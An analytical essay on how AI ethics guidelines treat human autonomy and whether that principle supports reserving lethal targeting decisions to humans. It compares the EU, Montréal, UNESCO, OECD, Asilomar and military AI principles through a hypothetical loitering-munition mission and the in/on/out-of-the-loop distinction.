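# Human autonomy in AI ethics guidelines and the decisions of autonomous weapons

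## Human autonomy, machine autonomy and the decision to use force

Respect for human autonomy is a central principle in guidelines on artificial intelligence (AI). The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group listed it first among its four ethical principles in 2019. The principle applies to cases as different as social media feeds that exploit a user's weaknesses and driverless cars that give the passenger no say. Some people also apply it to war and hold that a machine should never decide who dies.

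Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, date the dispute over them to the early 2000s. It became much more active in 2012, when the United States Department of Defense issued a directive on such weapons and campaigners published a report against "killer robots". A decade later, Taddeo and Blanchard still found opinion deeply polarised over whether their use is permissible. Part of the difficulty is that "autonomous" has a very different meaning when applied to a soldier than when applied to a missile.

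### Human autonomy

In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Carina Prunkl (2023) defines autonomy as a person's effective capacity to govern herself. An autonomous person can act on beliefs, values, motivations and reasons that are in some relevant sense her own. Prunkl finds two conditions in this definition, and a person can meet either one without the other.

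Authenticity requires that a person's beliefs and values not be the product of manipulation or some other distorting influence. A voter who changes her mind because a campaign has studied and exploited her fears has a problem of authenticity, even if nobody stops her from voting as she now wishes. Agency is the ability to act on one's beliefs and values, which requires real options. A patient whom a racially biased algorithm excludes from a treatment lacks agency, even though she knows what she wants.

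Prunkl uses the distinction between authenticity and agency to explain why official advice on autonomy seems inconsistent. Some bodies want to stop AI systems from deceiving people, which concerns authenticity, while others want people to keep their power to decide, which concerns agency. These concerns need different remedies, since a ban on manipulative advertising, for example, does not help a passenger who cannot override her car.

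Authenticity is harder to test than agency. Prunkl describes a prominent proposal by the philosopher John Christman, on which a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on it critically. An observer therefore cannot tell whether a desire is authentic just by watching what people do; someone has to give them the chance to reflect and then ask them. The debate on weapons focuses mostly on agency, and "human agency" there usually means a human's active part in a decision to use force. But authenticity is also at issue when an operator believes the shape on her screen is a tank because software drew a box around it.

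The autonomy discussed so far is personal autonomy, the running of one's own life. In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant used the word for moral autonomy, a rational being's capacity to bind itself by principles that it could will everyone to follow, whatever it wants and whatever an authority commands. A conscript has little personal autonomy, because the army decides where he sleeps and what he does all day, but he keeps his full moral autonomy and exercises it when he refuses an order to shoot prisoners. A rich man who does exactly as he pleases may have a great deal of personal autonomy and never exercise his moral autonomy.

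Kant also based human dignity on moral autonomy. In his view, people can bind themselves by reasons, and this gives each of them a worth that makes it wrong to treat them as mere objects. Most AI guidelines seem to be about personal autonomy, while much of the argument about machines and killing draws on moral autonomy, so a writer can shift from one to the other without noticing. The claim that only a being with a conscience may choose a military target may be true, but it needs its own argument, because it does not follow from the claim that people should be free to choose their own films and doctors.

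### Machine autonomy

Engineers call a system autonomous when it carries out a task without human intervention once switched on. Prunkl argues in a companion paper, *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, that this resembles human autonomy only superficially, if at all. Machine autonomy involves no consciousness or forming of values, and its worth is at most instrumental. People want a system to run by itself because the task then gets done, whereas many moral and political institutions rest on human autonomy as a value in its own right. Prunkl leaves open whether machines might one day acquire autonomy in the human sense.

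Taddeo and Blanchard take a more technical definition of machine autonomy from computer science. An artificial agent is autonomous if it can change its own internal state without another agent's direct intervention. Its internal state is its configuration at a given moment, such as the values and weights in a neural network. In their view, a landmine is not autonomous because it pursues no goal and merely reacts when someone steps on it. A system that follows fixed rules can be autonomous, so an autonomous weapon need not use AI. Systems that learn can also be autonomous, but learning is a further property, which they call adaptability. They attribute much of the difficulty of predicting autonomous weapons to it.

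Prunkl argues that delegating a task, to a person or to a machine, leaves autonomy intact as long as the delegation is voluntary and rests on informed consent. She is responding to the view of some writers that people must lose whatever autonomy machines gain, and she quotes one group of engineers who spoke of a "transfer" of human autonomy to the system. In her example, Sarah is busy and asks her friend John to buy the groceries and choose whatever he likes. Sarah has hardly given up her autonomy, since nobody forced her to ask him and nobody forces her to eat what he brings. Dependence does not by itself reduce autonomy either. People already depend on electricity and on one another, and what matters is whether a given dependence is legitimate.

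The argument is sound as far as it goes in showing that a machine working unattended does not in itself reduce the autonomy of the person who set it to work. Prunkl adds that the way people use autonomous systems can still damage autonomy, as when an automated loan refusal limits an applicant's options. This point matters for weapons because an attack, unlike Sarah's groceries, mostly affects people other than the person who launches it, and that person cannot consent for them.

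### What makes a weapon autonomous

Taddeo and Blanchard collected twelve official definitions of autonomous weapons from states and international organisations, put forward between 2012 and 2020. Several share the same core. In 2012, the US Department of Defense defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", where "engage" means attack. The definition expressly included weapons that a human supervises and can override. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body with a special role in the law of war, adopted a very similar definition in 2016.

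Other governments set a much higher threshold for calling a weapon autonomous. France required a total absence of human supervision, with no link to the chain of command, and added that such weapons did not yet exist. Britain required a system able to understand a commander's higher-level intent. China listed five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it kills regardless of conditions and targets. Taddeo and Blanchard object that definitions like these describe machines that nobody can build now or is likely to build soon, so a government can renounce "autonomous weapons" and still develop the weapons it wants. This is a good reason to prefer the lower threshold, even for someone who thinks that many of the weapons it covers are harmless.

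Diplomats have since moved towards that threshold. On 5 September 2026, a UN group of governmental experts working under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended three years of talks with a report that describes these weapons (Human Rights Watch, *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). According to a Greek press account, InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), 128 countries agreed on it. The description covers one or more weapons that can together identify, select and strike a target without human intervention.

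In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari calls the capacity to select a target without human intervention the definitional core of an autonomous weapon. A guided missile also flies to its target unaided, but a person has picked the target. The same test excludes most of what the public pictures as autonomous weapons. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that a remotely piloted drone can leave the choice of target and the shot entirely to its pilot.

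Weapons that meet the definition are already in service. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes armed forces using them against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often with a human supervising. The ICRC worries that these practices are becoming less restrictive.

### The steps of a decision to use force

A hypothetical example helps to distinguish the parts of such a decision. A commander wants to stop enemy tanks from crossing a stretch of country. She sends ten loitering munitions, small unmanned aircraft that circle over an area until they find a target, then fly into it and explode. Her orders limit them to attacking tanks within a square of five by five kilometres, for two hours. Each munition carries sensors, and software that compares the sensor data with a stored description of a tank. An operator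 in her unit launches them. At launch, the commander has good reason to think there are tanks in the square, but she does not know how many the munitions will find, or where.

The question of who decides to destroy a given tank has no single answer, because the decision has at least seven steps.

1. Setting the aim. Someone determines what the force is for: here, to stop the tanks from getting across.
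2. Choosing a class of target. The commander picks tanks and leaves out lorries, artillery and soldiers on foot.
3. Fixing the area and the time. She draws the square and sets the two hours.
4. Identifying an object. Someone or something settles that the thing beside this barn, now, is a tank.
5. Judging the attack lawful. Someone has to be satisfied that the law permits a strike on this object in these surroundings.
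6. Striking.
7. Calling off. Someone may cancel the strike, or the whole mission, if circumstances change.

Real targeting is more complicated. Taddeo and Blanchard cite work by Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli describing a process that runs through the tactical, operational, strategic and political levels, with many links between them. A government may have set the aim months before the commander hears of it. Taddeo and Blanchard also complain that none of the twelve definitions specifies which steps a machine takes over. The political scientist Heather Roff had raised a similar difficulty about the American text, asking whether "select" includes detecting the target. If a human still detects the target, an important ethical question no longer arises. In the example, the munitions both detect and select the target.

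The fifth step is awkward because a commander cannot make every legal judgment before launch. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. How much of this she can settle in advance depends on the target. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) classifies tanks, like warships and military radars, as military objectives by their nature. It contrasts them with a civilian bus that carried troops temporarily and then returned to carrying passengers. An attack on the bus could be lawful when the commander launched the munitions but unlawful by the time they hit. That risk is much lower with tanks, which is why the example uses them, but she still cannot know in advance who will be next to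 the tank or whether its crew will be trying to surrender.

Her order also illustrates which systems the UN definition counts as autonomous. Shortly before the expert group adopted its report, the chair explained how it had understood the text, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript. A system still counts as autonomous if those planning or carrying out an attack name only a class of targets and the system determines which objects within that class to attack. The case is different if they have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified. "Tanks in this square" is a class. If the commander had pointed to a column of six tanks on a certain road, the same munitions might not have counted as autonomous.

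### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe the human's role as in, on or out of "the loop", the cycle that runs from finding a target to striking it. These phrases are clearer when one specifies which of the seven steps the human keeps. The commander's mission could run in any of the three ways.

| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
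| Setting the aim | Human | Human | Human |
| Choosing a class of target | Human | Human | Human |
| Fixing area and time | Human | Human | Human |
| Identifying an object | Munition proposes, operator confirms | Munition | Munition |
| Judging the attack lawful | Operator, strike by strike | Commander in advance; operator may object | Commander, in advance only |
| Striking | Only on the operator's order | Munition, unless the operator stops it | Munition |
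| Calling off | Operator | Operator, while the radio link and the time allow | Nobody; the two-hour limit ends the mission |

The first three rows are the same in every column. A human therefore has a part in the attack even when "out of the loop", and people who use the phrase to mean otherwise overstate their case. In the last column, however, the human part is over before any particular tank comes into view.

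Usage varies. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) places under "on the loop" a self-aiming rifle that times its own shot but fires only at a target that a person has chosen. By the table it belongs under "in the loop", because it cannot fire without that choice. The entry's other hard case is a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area. The entry places this gun "out of the loop" because it selects and engages targets by itself, even though its commander can switch it off. It treats the difference between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" as one of degree. That difference depends heavily on speed. Phalanx, a gun that defends US Navy ships, and Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence, may both allow a human to step in, but no human can watch and react nearly as fast as these systems do.

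The operator's place in the loop does not neatly match the definitions of autonomous weapons either. Under the American text of 2012, the commander's munitions are autonomous weapons whether the operator is on the loop or out of it. Under a Dutch definition of 2017, which presupposes that nobody can stop the attack after launch, they are autonomous only if the operator cannot call them back. The UN group's chair stressed that what matters is what a system can do. On that reading, a munition that could find and strike tanks unaided might still count as autonomous even when an operator approves every strike.

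Taddeo and Blanchard conclude from such cases that autonomy and control are different things. A machine that does not need human intervention can still be under human control. How far a machine can operate on its own is a technical question, but engineering cannot settle how closely people ought to control it, which is a question of ethics and policy.

### Whose autonomy is at stake

In a footnote to her shopping example, Prunkl discusses Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls's proposal that humans should stay free to choose which decisions they delegate to AI, and to reverse the choice. She points out that nobody has made clear whether these "humans" are users, operators, citizens, or everyone. The proposal would require very different things depending on the answer, and for a weapon there are at least four candidates.

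The operator is the person closest to the machine. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Sari (2026) notes that the 2023 version of the US directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. An operator's agency depends on whether she can make a choice and have it take effect before the munition hits. Her authenticity depends on where her beliefs come from. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, threatens that authenticity. Prunkl also warns that people who routinely hand decisions to machines can gradually lose the competence to make them.

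The commander is in roughly the same position as Sarah. She chose to delegate, and she set the limits. However, A News explains that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. If her delegation must be informed to count as an exercise of her autonomy, then whether it counts depends largely on how well she understands what the munitions are likely to do inside her square.

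An autonomous weapon also affects the autonomy of the people in the tank and any civilians near it. Prunkl lists the deployment of military drones among the ways AI can directly restrict basic liberties, and death ends agency altogether. But a shell fired by a human gunner also ends the agency of those it kills. If autonomous weapons wrong the crew in some special way, the wrong must lie in how the decision was made, and critics appeal to human dignity to explain it.

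Finally, autonomous weapons may affect the autonomy of the citizens in whose name the commander fights. In a democracy, citizens govern themselves partly by controlling when their state uses force, and the reluctance of soldiers and voters has long helped to restrain states from going to war. Taddeo and Blanchard report the fear that widespread use of autonomous weapons would let leaders go to war without having to overcome that reluctance. This concern would remain even if the weapons struck only tanks, and giving an operator the power to approve each strike would do little to address it.

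## What AI ethics guidelines say about human autonomy and about weapons

Companies, governments and international bodies have published hundreds of ethical guidelines for AI since about 2016, nearly all of them voluntary. The argument that human autonomy forbids machines to kill is mostly missing from them. Many of the best-known guidelines contain a principle of autonomy, and several contain a rule about killing or about weapons, but they usually put that rule under a different heading and give a different reason for it.

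### The European expert group

The High-Level Expert Group, whose 52 members came from companies, universities and civil society, presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. The guidelines list respect for human autonomy first, before prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, openness about what a system does and why). The autonomy principle covers both authenticity and agency. It requires that people who interact with AI systems keep full and effective self-determination and remain able to take part in democratic life. AI systems should not unjustifiably subordinate, coerce, deceive or manipulate people. When people share work with machines, they should keep a meaningful opportunity to choose, and the group asked for human oversight for this purpose.

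How the principle applies to weapons depends largely on the words "over themselves", which limit it to a person's control over her own life. If the operator of the ten loitering munitions has to approve each strike, and the software shows her a new tank every few seconds, she could fairly complain that the system has subordinated her to its pace. But whether a tank crew survives is a matter of the crew's lives, not hers, and the crew do not interact with the munition in any ordinary sense. If "interacting" covered everybody on whom an AI system acts, the strike would violate the principle, but so would a strike by an AI-guided missile whose target a human had carefully picked, so the principle would have nothing to do with who decides.

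The passage on lethal autonomous weapons comes later, in a list of critical concerns that also includes covert AI systems and the scoring of citizens. The group feared an uncontrollable arms race, military settings in which humans give up almost all control, and malfunctions that nobody has guarded against. It backed a European Parliament resolution of September 2018 that called for a common, legally binding position on these weapons. The passage mentions neither autonomy nor dignity. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the group explained dignity as treating people as moral subjects and not as objects to sort and score, which is close to what many critics of these weapons mean by it.

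This omission is weak evidence of what the members believed, since some may have found the connection too obvious to write down. A good treaty could prevent the arms race, and good engineering might prevent the malfunctions. That leaves the loss of control, and the group did not explain why control matters. It might matter because it prevents accidents, because it leaves somebody to blame, or because a human being ought to make this kind of decision. Only the last reason could become an argument from autonomy, and the reader has to supply it. Campaigners and weapons makers therefore cannot cite the guidelines as authority for or against the view that respect for autonomy rules out autonomous weapons.

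The group's demand for oversight does not settle the matter either. The European Commission lists human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches, which the full guidelines define a little differently than military writers do. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle, which the group considered neither possible nor desirable in many cases. A human on the loop can intervene during design and monitor the system in operation. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity and decides whether, when and how to use it. The commander who draws a square on the map and sets a two-hour limit is in command in this sense. If the requirement applied to her munitions, it would not obviously require anyone to approve individual strikes, though the group added that less oversight calls for more testing and stricter governance.

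The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), released for comment four months before the final version, came closer to connecting autonomy with weapons. Its principle of autonomy ended with a call for arrangements to ensure human responsibility and accountability, and its passage on weapons stated that human beings "are, and must remain, responsible and accountable for all casualties". Together, these sentences could be read to mean that people keep their agency partly by answering for what AI systems do, and that deaths in war are the gravest case. The final version omits both sentences, along with the draft's remark that autonomous weapons can reduce collateral damage, "e.g. saving selectively children".

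One footnote in the draft discussed artificial moral agents, systems that reach moral judgements by themselves and act on them. The group noted that no current system can do this, but warned that developing such systems could threaten the values of autonomy and self-determination. This is an argument from human autonomy against machines that make moral decisions, but the group listed it among speculative long-term concerns and did not apply it to weapons.

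According to the draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI took its principles from Luciano Floridi's AI4People project, which had adapted them from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's principles of medical ethics. Medical ethics is mainly concerned with the patient's autonomy, which the doctor respects by asking for consent to act on the patient's body. The group followed this model closely in its draft. It derived autonomy from human dignity, and informed consent from autonomy, and it gave the "consumer or user" of an AI system a right to decide whether to be subject to AI decisions, a right to opt out and a right to withdraw. Nobody in a tank can opt out of an attack, whether a munition or a human gunner carries it out, so a model based on consent provides no way to distinguish the two attacks. This may be one reason why the principle of autonomy does not reappear in the weapons passage.

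Some members had wanted a prohibition. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, the list included research on autonomous weapons. Metzinger told them that industry representatives then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines". Of the group's 52 members, 23 came from companies and three from their lobbying associations, while only four were experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC held the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment, responsible for the deletion. This account comes from the losing side, but it fits the final guidelines, which list autonomous weapons as a concern and prohibit nothing. In the Business & Human Rights Resource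 Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject.

Lobbying may well explain why the red line was removed, but not why the guidelines do not connect weapons with human autonomy, since the draft's passage on weapons did not cite human autonomy either.

### Rules on killing that rest on responsibility

The *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) has a much blunter rule: "The decision to kill must always be made by human beings". It also forbids transferring responsibility for that decision to an AI system. The rule falls under the ninth of the declaration's ten principles, responsibility, rather than the second, respect for autonomy. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, Christophe Abrassart and colleagues wrote the declaration with the help of about 15 workshops with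 more than 500 citizens, experts and other participants.

Under the *Montréal Declaration*'s principle of autonomy, AI should give individuals more control over their lives and surroundings and let them pursue their own moral goals and their own idea of a life worth living. The declaration rejects oppressive surveillance that pushes people into a particular way of life, as well as propaganda and techniques that create dependence by capturing attention. The principle protects citizens and users, mostly from governments and companies, and does not mention killing.

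Another rule under responsibility covers decisions that affect a person's life, quality of life or reputation. A human being should make the final decision "where time and circumstance permit", and should make it freely and with adequate information. The rule on killing has no exception for time or circumstance. If a munition had three seconds before a tank disappeared into a wood, the general rule might allow the machine to decide, but the rule on killing would not.

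The demand for a free and informed decision does involve autonomy, because that is roughly what Prunkl means by an autonomous decision. The drafters seem to have thought that a person can answer for a decision only if it was really hers, which is plausible. But this makes the decision-maker's autonomy a condition of her responsibility, and doesn't make the rule on killing a way of protecting that autonomy. Someone who didn't care about the commander's autonomy could still accept the rule so that there would be someone to blame.

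The Declaration's last rule on responsibility has a weakness. Under this rule, it is unreasonable to blame developers or users when a proven, reliable AI system does harm while being used as intended. Suppose a reliable munition, used exactly as intended, mistakes a farm tractor for a tank and kills the driver. If nobody may blame the commander, there is a responsibility gap, in which a machine has caused a harm for which no human can fairly be held to account. It could be argued that the commander did not use the munition legitimately, because she should never have left the decision to kill to it. That may be right, but it depends on which of the seven steps in an attack is "the decision to kill". The Declaration does not specify whether it is the commander's decision that tanks in the square should be destroyed and their crews killed, or the munition's selection of which tanks to hit.

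UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) has much wider backing because the organisation's General Conference adopted it, although member states apply it voluntarily. None of its ten principles is devoted to autonomy, but other provisions support it. For instance, respect for privacy protects autonomy, and a passage on peaceful societies warns against AI that undermines autonomous decision-making. The Recommendation also raises the concern that AI might in the long run challenge people's sense of their own agency.

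UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence addresses life-and-death decisions twice. Under proportionality and doing no harm, it says "final human determination should apply" where a decision is hard to reverse or may involve life and death. Under human oversight, it says "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." The two rules differ slightly. An army could meet the first by having someone approve whatever the machine proposes, though it is hard to say whether that person really decides. The second allows exceptions, since it applies only "as a rule", but UNESCO does not list any. Neither sentence mentions weapons, and both cover a hospital's choice of who gets the last ventilator as much as an attack on a tank.

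UNESCO reasons that people may choose to rely on AI because it works well, and may cede control in limited contexts, but the choice remains theirs, and an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility. On this view, people exercise their agency when they delegate, and the rule about life and death decisions restricts what they may delegate. If the commander's autonomy were all that mattered, her free and informed decision to let the munitions choose among the tanks would be enough to permit it. UNESCO needs a further reason to stop her, and the reason it gives is responsibility. That responsibility need not be hers alone, because UNESCO wants a person or a legal entity to be answerable at every stage, and it counts oversight by the public, as well as by individuals, as human oversight.

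*AI for the armed forces does not need a special morality*, an essay on regulating autonomous weapons, draws a much stricter conclusion. It argues that the basic ethical principle behind UNESCO's recommendations permits autonomous weapons to target directly only enemy weapons systems. This limit is attractive because it would give negotiators something concrete, whereas the guiding principles that diplomats have agreed in Geneva only require humans to retain responsibility. But the phrases "as a rule" and "should" are too loose to support so firm a limit. The limit is also less clear than it looks, because a tank is a weapons system with people inside it. An unattended radar would clearly be a permitted target, but it is doubtful whether the commander's tanks would be, and crewed vehicles are among the targets for which armies most want such munitions.

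### The freedom to delegate

Some guidelines focus on protecting people's choice to delegate. One is the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. The group put "autonomous" in quotation marks because it held that only human beings can be autonomous in the ethical sense. By autonomy it meant people's capacity to set their own norms and live by them, which is closer to Kant's moral autonomy than to the personal autonomy of most guidelines. It concluded that people must keep control over such systems, know enough about them, and be able to choose whether, when and how to delegate to them. It also concluded that users must be able to intervene when they think morality requires it.

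The group came closer than the other drafters to connecting human autonomy with weapons, through the idea of responsibility. It discussed meaningful human control, a phrase from the weapons debate for human involvement that is informed, timely and effective enough to make the outcome a human's doing. The group wanted to apply this standard of control to AI in general, so that humans stay in control and are therefore morally responsible. One could argue from this that weapons must remain under meaningful human control, because autonomy brings responsibility and responsibility requires control. But the group did not claim that only a human may decide to kill, and its own principle makes that claim somewhat harder to support, because a commander who is free to choose whether, when and how to delegate may choose to delegate a great deal.

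The 23 Asilomar principles have the same difficulty. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published them in 2017 after a conference in California. Under the principle of human control, people "should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", to achieve objectives that people have chosen. Floridi and Cowls later proposed a similar rule. For *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, Conn (2017) asked several researchers what the principle would mean in practice. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene found it unclear what would violate the principle. He pointed out that AI is a human creation, so it is hard to think of a decision that humans have not in some sense delegated to it. For example, a person who controls a walking robot does not decide where each foot lands, but she has agreed to let the machine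 decide.

Greene's robot is a good model for the munitions. The commander has complied with the principle because she chose to let software select the tank, though she did not select it herself. Greene was more worried about open-ended tasks. An employer who tells a worker to solve a problem does not add that the worker must not murder anybody, because both take it for granted. It is hard to delegate anything to a flexible machine without delegating everything, since somebody would have to spell out all these background assumptions. The commander has the same problem on a smaller scale. When she orders an attack on tanks, she does not mention a tank that is carrying wounded soldiers, or one with children playing on it.

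The philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn that how much control people need depends on the decision, and that without control it may be unclear who is responsible. The Asilomar principle does not make this distinction between decisions. A separate principle calls for avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, but it gives no reason and does not mention delegation. Throughout the list, the word "autonomous" describes machines and never people.

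The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, revised its AI principles in May 2024. The principles list the autonomy of individuals, without defining it, among the values that those who build and run AI should respect, along with freedom, dignity and privacy. The OECD also asks for safeguards, such as a capacity for human agency and oversight, and for ways to override or shut down systems that threaten undue harm. The principles contain no rule about killing or weapons.

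| Document | Whose autonomy | Rule on killing or weapons | Stated reason for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles (2017) | No principle of human autonomy, but people choose what to delegate | Avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons | None |
| European Group on Ethics (2018) | Human beings as makers of their own norms; users | Keep weapons under meaningful human control | Moral responsibility, which the group links to autonomy |
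| *Montréal Declaration* (2018) | Individuals, mainly as citizens and users | Only humans may decide to kill | Human responsibility |
| EU expert group (2019) | People who interact with AI systems | No prohibition; support for a binding legal position | Arms race, loss of control, malfunction |
| UNESCO (2021) | No separate principle; other provisions protect autonomy | As a rule, do not cede life-and-death decisions to AI | Human responsibility and accountability; avoiding harm |
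| OECD (2024 revision) | Individuals | None | None |

### How often guidelines mention autonomy

In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 documents, which they found by searching the web systematically and following references from one document to the next. They coded the contents by hand under eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice or fairness in 68, freedom and autonomy in 34 (about 40 per cent), and dignity in 13. The figure of 34 probably overstates how many organisations have a principle of autonomy in Prunkl's sense, because the category also included terms such as consent, choice and liberty. Some documents referred to the freedom to withdraw consent, and others to freedom from manipulation or surveillance.

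Jessica Fjeld, Nele Achten and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, compared 36 prominent documents from governments, companies, advocacy groups and others. They found eight themes, none of which was autonomy. The closest, human control of technology, appeared in 69 per cent of the documents. That theme is broad, and only about a third of the documents called for a human to be able to review an automated decision, and fewer than a tenth for a right to opt out of such decisions.

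Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) compared the issues covered in 22 major guidelines, leaving out older ones and most of those that concerned a single country. Human autonomy appeared in roughly a third of the 22, as did a combined category for dual use, the military and an AI arms race. Privacy, fairness and accountability each appeared in around four fifths. *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, reviewed 200 documents and again found that transparency was the most common principle.

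Autonomy is therefore less universal than its place at the top of the European list suggests. The surveys record only whether a subject appears, so they cannot show whether anyone has derived a rule on weapons from autonomy. A guideline that covers both subjects counts towards both totals, whether or not it connects them. The categories also differ too much for the percentages to be compared directly. Fjeld and colleagues' 69 per cent for human control and Jobin and colleagues' 40 per cent for freedom and autonomy partly describe the same sentences under different labels. The counts also give a company's web page the same weight as a text that UNESCO's member states negotiated line by line.

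### Principles for armed forces

Armed forces have also drawn up their own lists. In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five principles for its AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means that personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use. "Governable" means, among other things, that a system can be switched off if it behaves in unintended ways. The department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires the use of AI in such weapons to be consistent with these principles. It is uncertain how much weight the principles carry in 2026, because in January of that year Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy in which he promised to remove "utopian idealism" from the department's approach to responsible AI.

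NATO adopted six principles in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. It kept them when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024. Britain's Ministry of Defence published five in June 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. In November 2024 it issued an internal directive, JSP 936, on how to put them into practice.

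None of these three lists includes human autonomy. This is understandable, since an army could hardly promise its recruits self-determination. A commander needs her subordinates to have sound judgement and to understand clearly who is responsible for the result, and the lists emphasise both. An army could still have adopted a principle that protects its soldiers' moral autonomy, but none of the lists contains one. Such a principle could, for example, guarantee that nobody has to approve a strike against her conscience because a machine recommends it.

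The British principle of human-centricity is the closest military counterpart to the civilian principle of autonomy. It requires respect for everyone who interacts with a defence AI system or is affected by one. The ministry expressly included the targets of military action, whom none of the civilian principles of autonomy mentions. However, the ministry explained respect as assessing a system's effects on people and making them as positive as possible. A munition that kills fewer bystanders than a human gunner could do well by that standard even if no human chose its target.

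The United States has also asked other governments to endorse its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. States that endorse it accept that military AI must comply with international law and that its use in operations should fall within a responsible human chain of command and control. The "autonomy" in the title refers to the autonomy of machines. A chain of command keeps people accountable by making each person answer to the one above, which is almost the opposite of self-government.

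Scholars have tried to apply civilian AI principles to military AI. In *Taming the Killer Robot*, Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt reviewed several sets of civilian principles and proposed eleven principles for engineers to build into the armed forces' autonomous systems. Their proposal is academic and not binding.

### The military exclusion in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 brought the expert group's work into European law but left out weapons. Its preamble cites the group's seven requirements and explains human agency and oversight to mean that AI serves people and respects their dignity and personal autonomy. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 2 excludes AI systems whose purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security, whether an army or a private company operates them.

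The legislators gave two main grounds for this exclusion in the preamble. Under the EU's treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The legislators also considered public international law the more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. Neither ground amounts to a judgement that autonomous weapons are acceptable. However, because of the exclusion, the Act gave the principle of autonomy some legal force for job applicants and borrowers but none for weapons. International humanitarian law does not fill this gap, because it contains no general principle of respect for human autonomy.

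The exclusion depends on what a system is for, not how it works. Software that finds people in drone footage falls outside the Act as long as its maker sells it only for military use. If the maker also sells it to mountain rescue teams, the Act applies. A police force that borrows an army's version must make sure its own use of the software complies with the Act.

The contrast is sharpest in face recognition. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to stay aware of automation bias. When a system identifies people at a distance, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for the police and border authorities. Once these rules apply, a football club will need two people to check a camera's match before it turns away a banned supporter. The Act does not require anyone to check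 the match when an army uses similar software, built only for war, to identify a target.

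## The view that only a human may decide to kill

Other writers have supplied most of the steps in an argument from human autonomy to a ban on machines that kill, though the guidelines do not make this argument themselves. Its simplest form has three premises.

1. Respect for human autonomy reserves the gravest decisions to human beings.
2. The decision to kill a person is one of the gravest.
3. An autonomous weapon takes that decision in place of a human being.
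4. So anyone who uses an autonomous weapon breaches respect for human autonomy.

The autonomy in question must be moral autonomy. A commander who sends out ten loitering munitions keeps control of her own life, so her personal autonomy gives no reason to stop her. The idea behind the first premise is that a decision to kill should come from a being that can weigh reasons, bind itself by them and refuse to kill.

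People who understand autonomy as the freedom to choose what to delegate will reject the first premise, as will those who think that only a weapon's results matter. Hardly anybody denies that killing is grave, but in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022) gives a reason to doubt that every choice of a target is a grave decision. He separates the "macro-choice" to attack a category of enemy from the "micro-choice" of one member of that category over another. In the running example, the commander makes the macro-choice to destroy the tanks in her square and kill their crews, and a munition makes the micro-choice of a particular tank. Leveringhaus points out that killing in war is already impersonal and to some extent arbitrary. A mortar shell fired at enemy positions kills whoever happens to be where it lands. If the macro-choice is the grave decision,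 a human has already made it before the munition selects a tank.

The philosopher Michael Robillard disputes the third premise. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, he argues that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. His 2017 post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, ends with the claim that there are "no killer robots, just us".

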